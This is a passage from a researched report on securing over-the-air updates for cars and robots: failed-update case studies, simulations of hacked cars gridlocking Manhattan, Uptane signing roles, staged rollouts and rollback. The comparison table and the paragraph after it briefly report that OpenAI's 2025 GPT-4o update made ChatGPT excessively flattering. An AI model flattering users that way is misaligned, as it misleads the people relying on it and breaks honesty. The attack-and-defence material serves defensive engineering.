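| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | A real pattern in the 21st place | Computers crashed | 78 minutes | About 99% online after ten days, many by hand |
| Tesla, 2021 | 11,728 cars | Not stated; fault followed waking from standby | Owners' reports | Less than a day | All but 17 cars within six days |
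| Jeep, 2025 | About 26,000 vehicles recalled | Not stated | Owners' reports | Same day | Earlier version from the next evening; final remedy weeks away or more |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | ChatGPT's users, about 500 million | Flattery | Users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring | Four days | About 24 hours |

OpenAI's update was the easiest to repair, but the company took the longest to withdraw it. A computer crash is obvious, but establishing that a model has become too agreeable takes many conversations and involves some disagreement about taste. A driving model that had become slightly too likely to pull out in front of other cars might take even longer to detect, because each incident would look like bad luck.

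### Why an attack would look different

The withdrawal times in the table are short because these faults appeared soon after installation. A dormant change, like the backdoor in M.E.Doc, would cause no symptoms in a small first group of cars, so the manufacturer would continue the release.

The repair times are also optimistic for an attack, because in all four cases the company still controlled its update channel and could use it to send the correction. The eScan attackers blocked further updates, and a manufacturer that suspected an intruder in its build system would not be able to send out anything safely until it knew what the intruder had changed.

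Accidents may also overstate the danger. CrowdStrike, Tesla, Jeep and OpenAI already had the keys and passwords they needed, which an attacker would first have to obtain. The four cases are also well known because they went badly. Microsoft calls incidents on the scale of CrowdStrike's infrequent, and manufacturers send out many updates that get no publicity, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often updates fail.

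The lack of known crashes in the two car cases is only partly reassuring, because the exposure lasted a few days and every car had a driver. The Jeep owner on the interstate steered onto the shoulder, but a driverless car that lost power would need enough working software and battery to do that itself.

### Stalling cars in Manhattan

Even the Jeep update affected only about 26,000 vehicles across two countries, and they failed at different times. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, physicists from Georgia Tech and the company Multiscale Systems, calculated what would happen if a large share of the cars in one city stopped at the same moment. They published the work in *Physical Review E* in 2019 as *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*.

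The researchers first simulated a three-lane road. Each car speeds up or slows down according to the gap in front of it, and changes lanes if that helps it and its neighbours. After 100 seconds of simulated driving, the program stops randomly chosen cars where they are. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85% of the runs. Thomas, in *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, a summary for the American Physical Society, gives 15%, which seems to be the share in which traffic kept moving. Neither figure is the probability of a real traffic jam, because the runs ranged from no cars stopped to all cars stopped.

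The researchers found that road closures depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre of lane, and almost not at all on the number of other cars on the road. A road closes when stopped cars happen to line up across all its lanes, with no gap wide enough for another car to get through. Physicists call this percolation. The researchers assumed that two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes close both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, which is twice the length a car takes up in dense traffic.

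This makes it possible to calculate the risk for any road. Let *q* be the chance that two randomly placed cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together, *n* the number of stopped cars in each lane, and *k* the number of lanes. Then:

probability of a closed road = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*k*−1))^(*n*^*k*)

On a two-lane road one kilometre long, *q*, the chance that a given pair of stopped cars closes the road, is 0.014 × (2 − 0.014), or about 2.8%. If each lane has six stopped cars, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs. The chance that none of them closes the road is 0.972 to the 36th power, or about 36%, so the chance that the road closes is about 64%. On a three-lane road with the same density of stopped cars, three of them have to line up, and the probability falls to about 15%. The formula agreed closely with the simulations, and with tests in which the researchers took recorded positions of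 real cars and treated a random selection as stopped.

The researchers then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. For a given density of stopped cars, the program closes each street at random with the probability the formula gives, then checks which intersections are still connected. The network breaks into separate pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, which is roughly 30% of the cars on the road in moderate traffic. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) gives a figure of 20% for rush hour.

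Access to hospitals and fire stations followed the same pattern. Nearly all of these sites remained reachable from anywhere when there were fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. Access fell steeply once the road network broke up, and above about 30 a hospital was reachable only from its own intersection. Georgia Tech warns that stalling 10% of cars at rush hour would seriously delay emergency vehicles. The researchers' figures show that this is too few to cut off the hospitals, so the warning must refer to ambulances stuck in slow traffic.

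Vivek and colleagues apply these thresholds to individual carmakers. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each account for about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. The researchers estimate that an attacker who stalled all of one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of causing citywide disruption, rising to more than 95% with two makers. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the 20% threshold. One maker's cars would reach 13 per kilometre of lane only if the lane held about 130 cars per kilometre, close to the maximum of about 143 that the researchers' spacing allows. The estimate also counts every car of that make, including older ones with no internet connection.

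The simulation assumes that the attack has already succeeded. The researchers told Georgia Tech that they are not cybersecurity experts and make no claim about how likely such an attack is. One of them, Jesse Silverberg, conceded to Thomas that stalling 30% of midday traffic would be difficult. The faulty updates suggest how hard it would be to stop the cars at the same time. Jeep owners had to accept the installation, and Tesla's fault appeared only in cars that had been in certain modes. A remote command, or a change set to take effect on a given date, would come much closer to the simultaneous stop in the model.

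The model also leaves out traffic that backs up from closed streets into open ones, public panic, and attackers who choose where cars stop. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, expects that including such effects would lower the number of cars needed. But the model also leaves out people pushing stalled cars to the kerb and calling tow trucks, which would raise the number. On a real street, people would start doing both within minutes, at least where there was room.

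*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) also modeled how traffic jams spread. On a simulated grid of 80 roads, blocking one road affected about 6% of routes at first, but the queue behind it grew until the whole grid was full. For Boston, Vivek used mobile phone records of rush-hour trips and found that almost 80% of the fastest routes passed through only 5% of the intersections. When those intersections were blocked in the model, stopped cars filled half the city within two to four hours.

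This result depends on drivers continuing to set out at the normal rush-hour rate for hours, on routes planned for clear roads. Many would hear the news and stay at home or turn round, so the Boston figures are better read as a worst case. There seems to be no independent test of either study and no real event to compare them with. New York has recorded at most about 30 simultaneous accidents, far below the threshold.

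Vivek and colleagues calculate that if 20 separate networks each served 5% of a city's connected cars, an attack on any one of them would have a less than 10% chance of fragmenting Manhattan's street network. The networks would also need separate software sources, because 20 networks that all install the same supplier's update would fail together. Fiat Chrysler, for example, put the same vulnerable radios into several of its brands.

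## Code signing and divided authority over updates

If a manufacturer signs all its firmware with one key, anyone with a copy of that key can write an update that the whole fleet will install. An employee with access to the signing system can do the same without copying the key. According to Medam and Bruce, manufacturers commonly keep signing keys in protected hardware. This makes a key hard to copy, but the hardware still signs whatever an authorised user submits. Medam and Bruce therefore include insiders at the manufacturer, its suppliers and its service companies in their list of likely attackers. These insiders can get round technical controls if the company's procedures are weak.

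Carmakers typically arrange their keys in layers. A root key authorises several intermediate keys, which sign the firmware, so a manufacturer can cancel one supplier's key without replacing the rest. Using one signing key for several product lines, which Medam and Bruce list as a common mistake, undoes part of this benefit. Even without that mistake, an attacker who steals one intermediate key can attack every car that trusts it.

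### Four roles in place of one signature

The Update Framework, a design for protecting servers that distribute software, is based on the expectation that attackers will sometimes get in. Kuppusamy and colleagues, who built Uptane on it, explain that it is meant to limit the damage from a compromise rather than prevent one. They name 17 organisations and projects, including Microsoft and GitHub, whose repositories attackers had compromised at least once by 2016.

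The framework replaces the single signature on each image with four small files, each signed by a different role. A role is a person or machine with its own keys.

- The root role signs a list of the public keys that belong to all four roles. A device trusts only keys on this list, so the company cancels a stolen key by publishing a new list without it.
- The targets role signs a list of images, with the name, size and hash of each. This does the job of an ordinary code signature.
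- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of all the targets files, which tells a device what the company released together.
- The timestamp role signs a short file that identifies the latest snapshot.

Every file also has a version number and an expiry date. If an attacker who controls the mobile network keeps sending a car last month's files, their signatures are valid, but the car rejects the timestamp file once it expires and can report a problem. If the attacker sends an old targets file with a new snapshot, the version numbers do not match.

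The company can replace even the root keys. A new list of root keys needs signatures from enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. The lists are numbered consecutively, so a car that has stood in a garage for three years can fetch and check each list it missed, in order.

Separate roles let the company keep its most sensitive keys offline. The timestamp key has to stay online because it is used so often. An intruder who steals it can hide new updates from the fleet but cannot use it to sign a malicious image.

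The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. A manufacturer can let its brake supplier sign images only for that supplier's control units, so a key stolen from the supplier cannot be used to authorize engine software. The manufacturer can also require two delegates, such as the supplier and its own testing department, to sign the same image.

### Two repositories that have to agree

Offline keys are more awkward to use for cars than for office computers because each car has its own mixture of control units, hardware versions and installed software. A server has to work out the right set of images when the car asks and sign the answer automatically, which requires online keys, the easiest kind to steal.

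Uptane divides this job between two repositories, each with its own four roles. People run the image repository. It holds all the images, gives every car the same files, and changes perhaps every two weeks or once a month, so its targets keys can stay offline. The director repository is an automated system with online keys. It consults a database of every vehicle's control units and signs fresh instructions for each car. A braking update then goes through these steps, according to Uptane's standard:

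1. One control unit, the primary, sends the director the units' signed reports of their installed software.
2. The director works out which images are compatible and signs a targets file that assigns an image to each unit by its serial number.
3. The primary gets the current time from a secure source. It then checks the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files, in that order.
4. It checks the same four files from the image repository.
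5. It compares the two targets files. For every image the director has assigned, the file name, length and hashes must be identical in both.
6. It downloads the image, checks its hash and passes it to the braking unit, which makes its own checks before installing and then reports the result.

In the delivery robot example, the genuine file had the hash 4 and the altered one had the hash 18. An attacker with the director's key could sign an instruction to install the altered file, but the image repository's list would still contain 4, so the robot would reject the file.

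Steps 3 to 5 make up full verification. The primary must perform it and the other units should, but some have too little processing power or memory. The standard allows these units to perform partial verification, in which they check the time and the director's targets file but ignore the image repository. Uptane's deployment guide acknowledges that an attacker who has the director's targets key and can send messages on the car's internal network could make such a unit install malicious software. These units also do not read root lists, so the manufacturer has no truly secure way to cancel a stolen key for them. Each manufacturer decides which of its control units perform only partial verification.

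The damage from each stolen key follows from the duties of the roles and the deployment guide, though the standard does not list it. The table covers the case where the attacker can also deliver files to the car.

| Keys the attacker holds | Damage that remains possible | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp key of one repository | Cars miss new updates | The key cannot sign images |
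| Snapshot key of one repository | None by itself | The timestamp file contains the genuine snapshot's hash |
| All the director's online keys | Missing updates; genuine images that do not work together; malicious software on units with partial verification | For malicious software, the attacker must also reach the car's internal network |
| One supplier's key | Signed malicious images for that supplier's units | Cars install them only if both repositories offer them |
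| Image repository's targets key | Signed malicious images for any unit | Cars install them only if the director assigns them |
| Root keys of one repository | Replacement of all that repository's keys; the manufacturer may lose the ability to cancel them remotely | The other repository still has to agree, except on units with partial verification |
| Key of the time source | Every file looks expired, or expired files look current | Cars still refuse older software |
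| Signing keys of both repositories | Malicious software on any unit | Nothing in the design |

The standard's threat model assumes that an attacker may control either repository but never both, which excludes the case in the last row. Offline keys make this assumption plausible. The deployment guide accepts even a key on a USB stick in a safe deposit box, provided that nobody can reach the key from the repository. But for most uses the guide prefers to keep the image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys online. Then an attacker who steals one supplier's key and breaks into both servers can install malicious software on that supplier's units. The same manufacturer also runs both repositories, so an executive, or a government that can give the company orders, could have the same image signed in both.

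### Requiring more than one signature

Any role can have several keys and a threshold, the number of them that must sign. Suppose a role has three keys, each with a 0.05 chance of theft, independent of the others. If a valid file needs two signatures, an attacker has to steal two keys or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

If each of three signing keys independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, requiring two signatures reduces the risk of a forged approval to about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the risk with a single key. Requiring all three would reduce it to 0.0125%, but then the loss of any key would stop the company from signing. If each key also has an independent 5% chance of being lost, the chance of that would be about 14%, compared with 0.7% under the two-of-three rule. For the director's root role, Uptane's deployment guide gives the example of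 eight administrators and a threshold of at least five keys. With the same 5% chance of theft for each key, the chance of thieves obtaining five or more would be about 1 in 65,000.

These figures assume that the thefts are independent, which is rarely quite true inside one company. Suppose one administrator manages all three keyholders' computers, and an intruder has a 0.01 chance of taking over the administrator's account and getting all three keys at once. If each key's total risk of theft stays at 0.05, the two-of-three rule fails with a probability of about 0.015, twice the earlier figure. If every theft happened this way, the extra keys would add no protection.

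An insider raises the probability of a successful attack even further. A keyholder who wants to attack the fleet already has one signature and needs only one of the other two keys, so the probability of success is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. That figure counts only theft, and a trusted colleague may be able to get the second signature by asking for it on what looks like a routine release. The rule is still worth having, because with a single key this insider would be certain to succeed. It works best when the signers belong to different departments, use separate equipment and have the time and knowledge to question what they sign.

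Tesla appears to have a rule of this kind. According to Tesla North's *Tesla to Senate*, Tesla executive Lars Moravy said at the Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that "two people must sign off with individual keys" before firmware can reach a vehicle. Finviz gives the same account. Moravy's prepared statement, *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), does not mention the rule, so the public evidence for it is his spoken remark.

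If Moravy's remark is accurate, no Tesla employee can send firmware to the fleet alone. How well this rule protects against an outside intruder depends on where Tesla enforces it. If each car checks for two signatures, the intruder needs both keys. If a server counts the two approvals and then signs with one company key, an intruder who controls the server can sign firmware without either approval. Moravy's remark is consistent with both arrangements. A check in the car would also have to work correctly, unlike the one that Keen Security Lab bypassed in 2017. The remark concerned firmware, so the rule may not cover remote commands like the one Jason Hughes used to move a Tesla while he was in another state.

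### What analysts found in the designs

*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) tests Uptane's design using a mathematical model of the protocol. Two programs search the model for any sequence of events that breaks a security rule. One works out which messages an attacker could forge or repeat with a given set of keys, and the other explores how the servers and control units would respond. The analysis covers eight rules, including that no control unit accepts software written by an attacker, and nine situations, from no attacker to one who has compromised the supply chain. In 69 of the 72 combinations, the programs determined whether the rule held.

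The team focused on control units with partial verification. Without any keys, an attacker who controlled the networks inside and outside the car could keep these units on old software but could not install malicious software on them. With the director's keys, the attacker could install malicious software. An earlier analysis had concluded that the attacker would also need the image repository's targets keys. In the model, stealing the image repository's keys in addition to the director's changed none of the eight results, because units with partial verification never check that repository.

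Lorch and colleagues rediscovered all five weaknesses that others had reported and found six more, which let an attacker block updates or cause the wrong ones to be installed. Some came from gaps in Uptane's standard and deployment guide, which were unclear, for example, about whether a control unit should continue with an update when it receives no trustworthy time. Others came from optional features. If a manufacturer leaves out two optional kinds of version number, an attacker with no keys can return a unit to older software. The body responsible for the standard confirmed the findings and corrected two of the weaknesses in version 2.1. Work on others was continuing when the paper appeared.

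A proof about a design does not cover the software that a carmaker installs. Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, freely available implementation of Uptane. The implementation in Automotive Grade Linux, whose users include Toyota, Honda and Ford, left out parts of the verification. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that it uses Uptane even though its cars skip some of the checks. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which attacks on Uptane became feasible once implementers omitted defences such as the expiry check.

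Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh (2022) of Coventry University attacked a working sample implementation of Uptane in *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates*. They drew attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the steps it requires, and wrote software that turned the trees into 15 tests. The implementation failed seven, and in six of those the team could read updates or overload part of the system until it stopped responding. When they overloaded the server that supplies the time, the car's primary unit waited indefinitely, apparently because it had no time limit programmed.

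As the design predicts, the primary unit rejected malicious firmware when the team had valid keys for either repository alone, and accepted it when they had keys for both, which was the seventh failure. It also rejected outdated files. These results are good evidence that the comparison between the repositories works when programmed properly, but they are weak evidence about cars on the road, because the team tested a sample program on their own computers, and Lorch and colleagues later described that program as obsolete.

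Hagen and colleagues, from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, examined a different design called UniSUF, in which the manufacturer's system prepares a separate package for each vehicle and no other vehicle can use that package. They modeled the design's requirements and used a program called ProVerif to check them against an attacker who can intercept, change and insert any message. The requirements held, including that the software stays secret and that a vehicle cannot return to an earlier version. The researchers also argued that every update eventually finishes, but did not check this by machine.

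Their proof assumes that the manufacturer's root certificate, on which the car's trust in every other key depends, is safe. It therefore covers attacks over the network but not what an insider with the root key could do. One of the researchers, Kim Strandberg of Volvo Cars, also helped design UniSUF, so the team knows the system better than outsiders would but has less reason to question its assumptions.

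Medam and Bruce, who surveyed the security chips in control units, add several errors that can defeat a sound design in production. Some units check the signature but not all the details that accompany the image. Others leave factory debugging connections open or have too little protection against the installation of older versions. Medam and Bruce conclude that signatures alone are insufficient and that how a company manages its keys over a vehicle's life matters equally. They ran no tests of their own, so their list identifies faults to look for but not how many vehicles have them.

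### Checking how the software was made

A signature shows who approved a piece of software, not what the software does, even when several people sign. The signers normally approve a file that came from the company's build system. If an intruder has altered that system, as happened at SolarWinds, they will unknowingly sign the malicious version, and both of Uptane's repositories will offer it.

Independent rebuilding addresses part of this problem. A second team builds the same source code on separate computers and compares the hash of its result with the hash of the file awaiting release. If an intruder has altered one build system, the hashes differ. The method requires builds that produce exactly the same file every time, which ordinary builds often don't. For instance, a program that records its build date has a different hash every day. Engineers first have to find and remove all such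 differences, or they won't be able to tell tampering from harmless mismatches.

A carmaker that never receives its supplier's source code cannot rebuild the software image to check it. Instead, the supplier could build the image twice on separate systems, or let a testing laboratory do the second build under a confidentiality agreement, and the carmaker would compare only the hashes.

Build records show how each file was produced. At every step, the person or machine responsible signs a list of the input and output files with their hashes. For a braking update, a reviewer would sign a record approving source code with a certain hash, and the build server would sign another showing that it turned code with that hash into the image. If someone swaps the code between review and build, the hashes in the two records do not match. But a compromised build server can sign a false record, so the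 records work best together with rebuilding, where two servers have to report the same output.

Uptane's standard refers manufacturers to in-toto, a framework for build records. The Uptane community has also approved an addition called Scudo, which combines such records with Uptane's own files. As of version 2.1 of the standard, the deployment guide might formally recommend Scudo in future but does not yet do so, so a manufacturer can follow the standard in full without keeping any build records.

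A public log makes it harder to send out an update secretly. The company enters the hash of every release in a list that anyone can read. Each entry also depends on the hashes of the entries before it, so anyone with an older copy can detect if an entry is later changed or deleted. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites. If cars installed only images in the log, an attacker who had stolen all the signing keys could still send out a malicious update, but would have to list it publicly. The manufacturer could then notice a release it had not made, and outsiders could notice a special version intended for a few cars, such as one a government might order.

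A log can prevent an attack only if somebody reads it. It would suit carmakers better than rebuilding because they would have to publish only hashes, not source code. Outside access to the firmware itself can also be useful. Kaspersky traced the Keenadu backdoor through Alldocube's published firmware, which it could not have done with hashes alone.

Manufacturers publish little about whether they use any of these methods, so it is unclear how many vehicles benefit from them. All three would have missed the malicious code that Jia Tan placed in the public source of XZ Utils, since a faithful rebuild of malicious source produces a malicious program. They would also miss locks like those researchers reported in Newag's trains, if the manufacturer had put them there itself. Only reading and testing the code can deal with such cases.

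### Cost, speed and complexity

Uptane's deployment guide gives no price for adopting the design, but it suggests that the cost is minimal, and may even be negative, for a manufacturer that builds a new update system around Uptane. A manufacturer that already has an update system can buy a product, which ties it to a vendor that might go out of business, or build its own, which requires substantial work. These estimates come from people who promote Uptane, but the guide also warns that companies may try to save money by skipping regular key replacement, which it considers one of the most important parts of the design.

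Small control units also need time to check each extra signature, and a brake controller cannot delay the car's start-up. Medam and Bruce expect this problem to grow, because future signature methods that resist quantum computers may need larger keys and longer calculations, while the car keeps the same chip for life. More units might then have to use partial verification, where Lorch and colleagues found most of the attacks that are possible once someone has the director's keys.

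Offline keys can slow urgent repairs, because someone has to fetch a key and sign the corrected image. They don't delay stopping a bad update, since the director can stop assigning an image at once without an offline signature. Tesla began sending out its correction to the faulty 2021 driving software about a day after the first complaints, and a few keyholders on call could probably have signed it within that time.

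The more serious objection to Uptane is its complexity. A single signature check is short enough for one engineer to review. Uptane has eight roles across two repositories, two levels of verification, and optional features that turn out to matter. Specialists were still finding gaps in its documents eight years after its designers first published it. A company that makes a few thousand delivery robots may implement the full design badly. It could start by making each robot itself require signatures from two people who keep their keys on separate equipment. That would stop a lone insider or the thief of a single key, and a small team could test it thoroughly. It would not protect the robots if the company's build system inserted malicious code before both people signed.

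## Staged rollouts, rollback and limits kept on board

Signature checks cannot protect a fleet from a bad update that the right people have approved. The manufacturer can still limit the damage by sending the update to a few vehicles first and keeping the previous version ready to restore. It can also build the vehicles so that ordinary updates cannot remove certain limits.

### Releasing an update in stages

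CISA wrote *Safe Software Deployment* (2024) with the FBI and the Australian government. It came out three months after a faulty CrowdStrike file crashed millions of computers, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) referred to that outage when introducing it. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google contributed to the guidance.

In a staged rollout for cars, the company's own employees install the update first. Then a small share of customers gets it, a step that engineers call a canary release. The company watches measures it chose beforehand, such as how often a control unit restarts. If a measure passes its threshold, the release stops. Otherwise it widens in further steps. CISA recommends an automatic breaker or the equivalent of an emergency stop button, written thresholds for acceptable error rates, and regular drills. Changes to settings should go through the same stages as code.

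CISA does not recommend a size or waiting time for any rollout stage, and expects companies to set their own standards and adjust them with experience. It wrote the guidance mainly for makers of software for laptops, phones and online services, and notes that other fields may need a different balance.

Uptane, the two-repository design, suits staged rollouts because its director repository assigns software to each car individually. Uptane's deployment guide advises manufacturers to try new images on reserved vehicles first. The guide's procedure then goes straight to all affected vehicles, but a manufacturer could easily add stages in between.

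### What a first stage can detect

Suppose an update has a fault that shows once in 10,000 vehicle-days, where a vehicle-day is one car in use for one day. The first stage has 10,000 cars. Each car has a 0.9999 chance of getting through a day without the fault, so the chance of seeing at least one case on the first day is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

After three days the exponent is 30,000 and the chance is 95%. It falls quickly if the stage is smaller or the fault rarer.

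| Fault shows once in | Cars in first stage | Seen after 1 day | After 3 days | After 14 days | Days needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 vehicle-days | 10,000 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 3 |
| 10,000 vehicle-days | 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 75% | 30 |
| 10,000 vehicle-days | 100 | 1% | 3% | 13% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 vehicle-days | 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 13% | 300 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault requires three times as many vehicle-days as the average interval between cases. A fleet of 4 million cars would have about four cases a day of the fault in the last row. That fault would therefore probably appear on the first day of the full release, even if it had not appeared in two weeks of the first stage.

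Faults that cause trouble on the road are often much more common than this. Faulty driving software that Tesla released in 2021 led to 39 customer reports among 11,728 cars, or about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first stage of 1,000 cars would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one report, while a stage of 100 cars would have had only a 28% chance.

The company also has to recognise the fault when it occurs. Suppose cars on the old version give five false collision warnings per 10,000 vehicle-days, and the new version raises this to six. With 10,000 cars, one extra warning a day is well within chance variation. Over 20 days, the company would expect 100 warnings from the old version and would typically see 120 from the new one. The standard deviation is about 10, so the excess is two standard deviations, enough to suggest a real increase. Detection therefore takes about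 20 days instead of three.

CISA advises companies planning a staged rollout to consider differences in hardware, firmware versions, connection quality and geography, not just the number of devices. A fault that appears only in frost, for example, would go unnoticed in ten thousand cars updated in a warm region in June.

No first stage is large enough to measure the rarest and worst outcomes. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated that the robotaxi company Waymo, with the number of cars it had at the time, would need about 20 years without a death to show that its cars match the fatality rate of human drivers. Waymo has grown since, so the wait should be shorter, but it is still far longer than anyone would hold back an update.

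All these figures assume that a fault appears at a steady rate. Accidental faults often come close to that, but sabotage may not, so staged rollouts limit accidents better than attacks.

### What Waymo and Tesla have disclosed

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how their employer, Waymo, approves new driving software. Teams assess each version against twelve criteria, including cybersecurity and the predicted rate of collisions compared with human drivers. A safety board then decides whether to release the version and, if so, sets a gradual rollout across the fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at the start to check whether the cars perform as predicted.

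The board also caps the number of miles the fleet may drive on the new version and divides those miles among cities, because a version that works in one city's rain may encounter heavier rain in another. The cap limits the harm from a fault that nobody has noticed. If a version caused one injury per million miles and the cap were 2 million miles, the company would expect two injuries before it had to review the decision.

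Waymo (2025) describes monitoring as a way to catch new risks as well as control known ones. A team that watches the cars in service can have all or part of the service suspended. According to Favarò and colleagues, single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted one already under way. Waymo has published nothing closer to a measured result on the subject, but the paper does not give the number of such events or describe them. It also omits the size and length of the rollout stages, so outsiders cannot do the calculation above for Waymo.

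Waymo also opens new cities in stages. Waymo (2026) announced that driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would open to employees first and the public later. Because the company runs its own taxis, it does not have to wait for owners to accept an update or bring a car in.

Tesla has disclosed less. In his written statement to the Senate in February 2026, Moravy described over-the-air updates as a way to "continuously improve performance" and argued that federal safety rules do not adequately address them. He did not mention staged rollouts, rollback or limits on what an update can change.

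Neither CISA nor Waymo reports how many faults staged rollouts have caught. The argument for staging relies on simple arithmetic and on accidents such as CrowdStrike's, where the faulty file skipped the stages. If the rollout had stopped after 1% of the affected computers received that file, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

### Going back to the previous version

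Vehicles that have already installed a bad update need a rollback, which is quickest if each vehicle stores two complete copies of its software. The vehicle runs one copy while it writes the update over the other, then restarts from the updated copy. If the updated copy fails, the vehicle can go back to the old one.

The device has to detect the failure itself, because software that won't start cannot report it. CentOS's *Handling unattended updates*, from the documentation for a version of Linux used in cars, describes a counter that falls by one each time the device tries to start. If the counter reaches zero, the device returns to the old copy. Additional software can run health checks after each start. SWUpdate, an open-source update program, also records when an installation begins and whether it finishes, so that the device can recognise an interrupted one. This record is essential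 in a device with room for only one copy, because a power cut during installation can leave it with no complete version. Apertis' *System updates and rollback*, a design document for another version of Linux, adds that updates should also survive low voltage, lost connections and full storage.

A device can only detect the failures that its checks test for. A car that starts normally but brakes slightly late would pass every check described here. The Jeep hybrids of October 2025 lost power on the road, some time after starting, so a counter of failed starts would probably not have detected the fault. In such cases the manufacturer has to order the rollback. Jeep owners then had to download the earlier version over the mobile network, which would have been unnecessary if their cars had stored a copy.

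UN Regulation No 156, in the copy hosted by Glama, requires that after a failed or interrupted update a vehicle can either restore the previous version or enter a safe state. A manufacturer can therefore comply with a car that stays parked until a technician arrives, although Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, summarises the requirement as restoring the previous version. A car may also begin an update only if it has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. These rules cover updates that fail to install, not updates that install correctly and then make the car drive badly.

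### When the old version has a known vulnerability

Rollback conflicts with the rule against reinstalling old versions with known flaws. Uptane, for example, refuses older software by default.

A separate security counter lets a device return to some earlier versions while refusing those with security flaws that have since been fixed. In Trusted Firmware-M, security software for small processors, developers raise this counter only when a release fixes a security flaw, according to *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*. The device refuses any version whose counter is lower than that of the installed version. Suppose version 11 of the braking software has counter 3. Version 12 fixes a security flaw and has counter 4, and version 13 adds a minor feature and keeps counter 4. A car on version 13 can go back to 12 but not to 11.

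If the braking fault is in version 12, however, the cars running it have nothing to go back to. The manufacturer must either write a new version that keeps the security fix and removes the fault, which takes time, or knowingly reopen the security flaw by returning to the old version. In Uptane, people would do the latter by using offline keys to give the old image a higher counter, which is cumbersome but prevents an intruder on the director server from doing it alone. Uptane's guide also describes a simpler method, never raising the counters, but advises against it because that intruder could then install obsolete software.

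The device must also wait until the new version has passed its health checks before raising its stored counter. If it raises the counter earlier and the new version fails, it will reject its own spare copy. Manufacturers can make the conflict rarer by releasing security fixes without new features that might force a rollback.

After an attack, a rollback ordered over the air may not be trustworthy, because an intruder who controls a unit can make it send false reports about which software it runs. If someone has stolen keys, Uptane's guide advises the manufacturer to replace them, restore its repository from an offline backup and update the affected vehicles by hand, for instance at a dealership. The guide also recommends a safety inspection if the director's keys were among those stolen. Updating by hand is the most reliable method and also the slowest, as the Jeep recall of 2015 showed.

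### Urgent fixes that have to wait

Staging delays good updates too. Suppose a manufacturer has a security fix for 1 million cars and sends it to 1% of them at first, to 10% after three days, and to all of them four days later. Then 990,000 cars go without the fix for the first three days and 900,000 for the next four, a total of 6.57 million vehicle-days.

Whether staging a fix is worthwhile depends on how likely the fix is to be faulty. Suppose one fix in 200 disables every car that installs it, and that the first stage always reveals this. Releasing the fix to everyone at once would disable 5,000 cars on average (1,000,000 ÷ 200), while releasing it in stages would disable only 50. Staging is better unless attackers would harm more than 4,950 cars during the week, or about 700 a day. That is unlikely if an attacker has to stand near the car to exploit the flaw. An attacker who can exploit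 a flaw over the mobile network might reach that number within an hour.

The risk also grows once the first stage begins. CISA warns that attackers study security fixes to learn which flaws they repair, then target customers who have not installed them. It therefore asks companies to consider releasing urgent fixes at a different speed. Apertis's designers suggest that the manufacturer notify devices of a critical fix instead of waiting for them to ask, which shortens the delay without skipping a stage.

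A central measure can sometimes protect the fleet while a fix is rolled out in stages. Sprint protected the Jeeps this way in 2015 with a block on its network. CISA suggests disabling the faulty part of a system as a recovery strategy, and a manufacturer could do the same with a vulnerable feature.

Owners also delay updates. CISA advises manufacturers to let customers control the update schedule, but warns that staying on an older version creates unmanaged risks. A compromise for cars would be to let the owner choose the hour of installation but not postpone a safety fix indefinitely.

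### Limits that an ordinary update cannot change

CISA notes that engineers can design systems to fail safely even when they receive malicious code or settings, but it spends only two sentences on this and describes no method. For a vehicle or robot, it means having some limits that the update channel cannot change.

One way to keep limits on board is a separate safety controller, a small computer between the driving software and the motors. It compares each command with fixed limits and blocks or reduces any command that exceeds them. Its program is stored in memory that only a technician with a cable can change, or that nobody can. Suppose the delivery robot from the signature example had a controller that limits it to 6 km/h. A thief with the signing key could install the altered file with a top speed of 20 km/h, and the signature check would accept it, but the controller would still hold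 the robot to 6 km/h. Because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, the robot would hit a pedestrian with 9% of the energy it would have at 20 km/h.

Fixed limits work less well for cars. A car has to reach motorway speed, brake hard and swerve, and any of these can kill someone if done in the wrong place. A controller can still rule out some combinations, such as turning the wheel fully at high speed. The Jeep's control units similarly restricted diagnostic commands according to the car's speed, though an attacker might have been able to remove the restriction. A limit is independent only if the software that enforces it is updated by a different route from the software it restrains.

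If the limit is wrong, this independence prevents the manufacturer from correcting it over the air, and every owner has to visit a workshop. The controller's program should therefore be short enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

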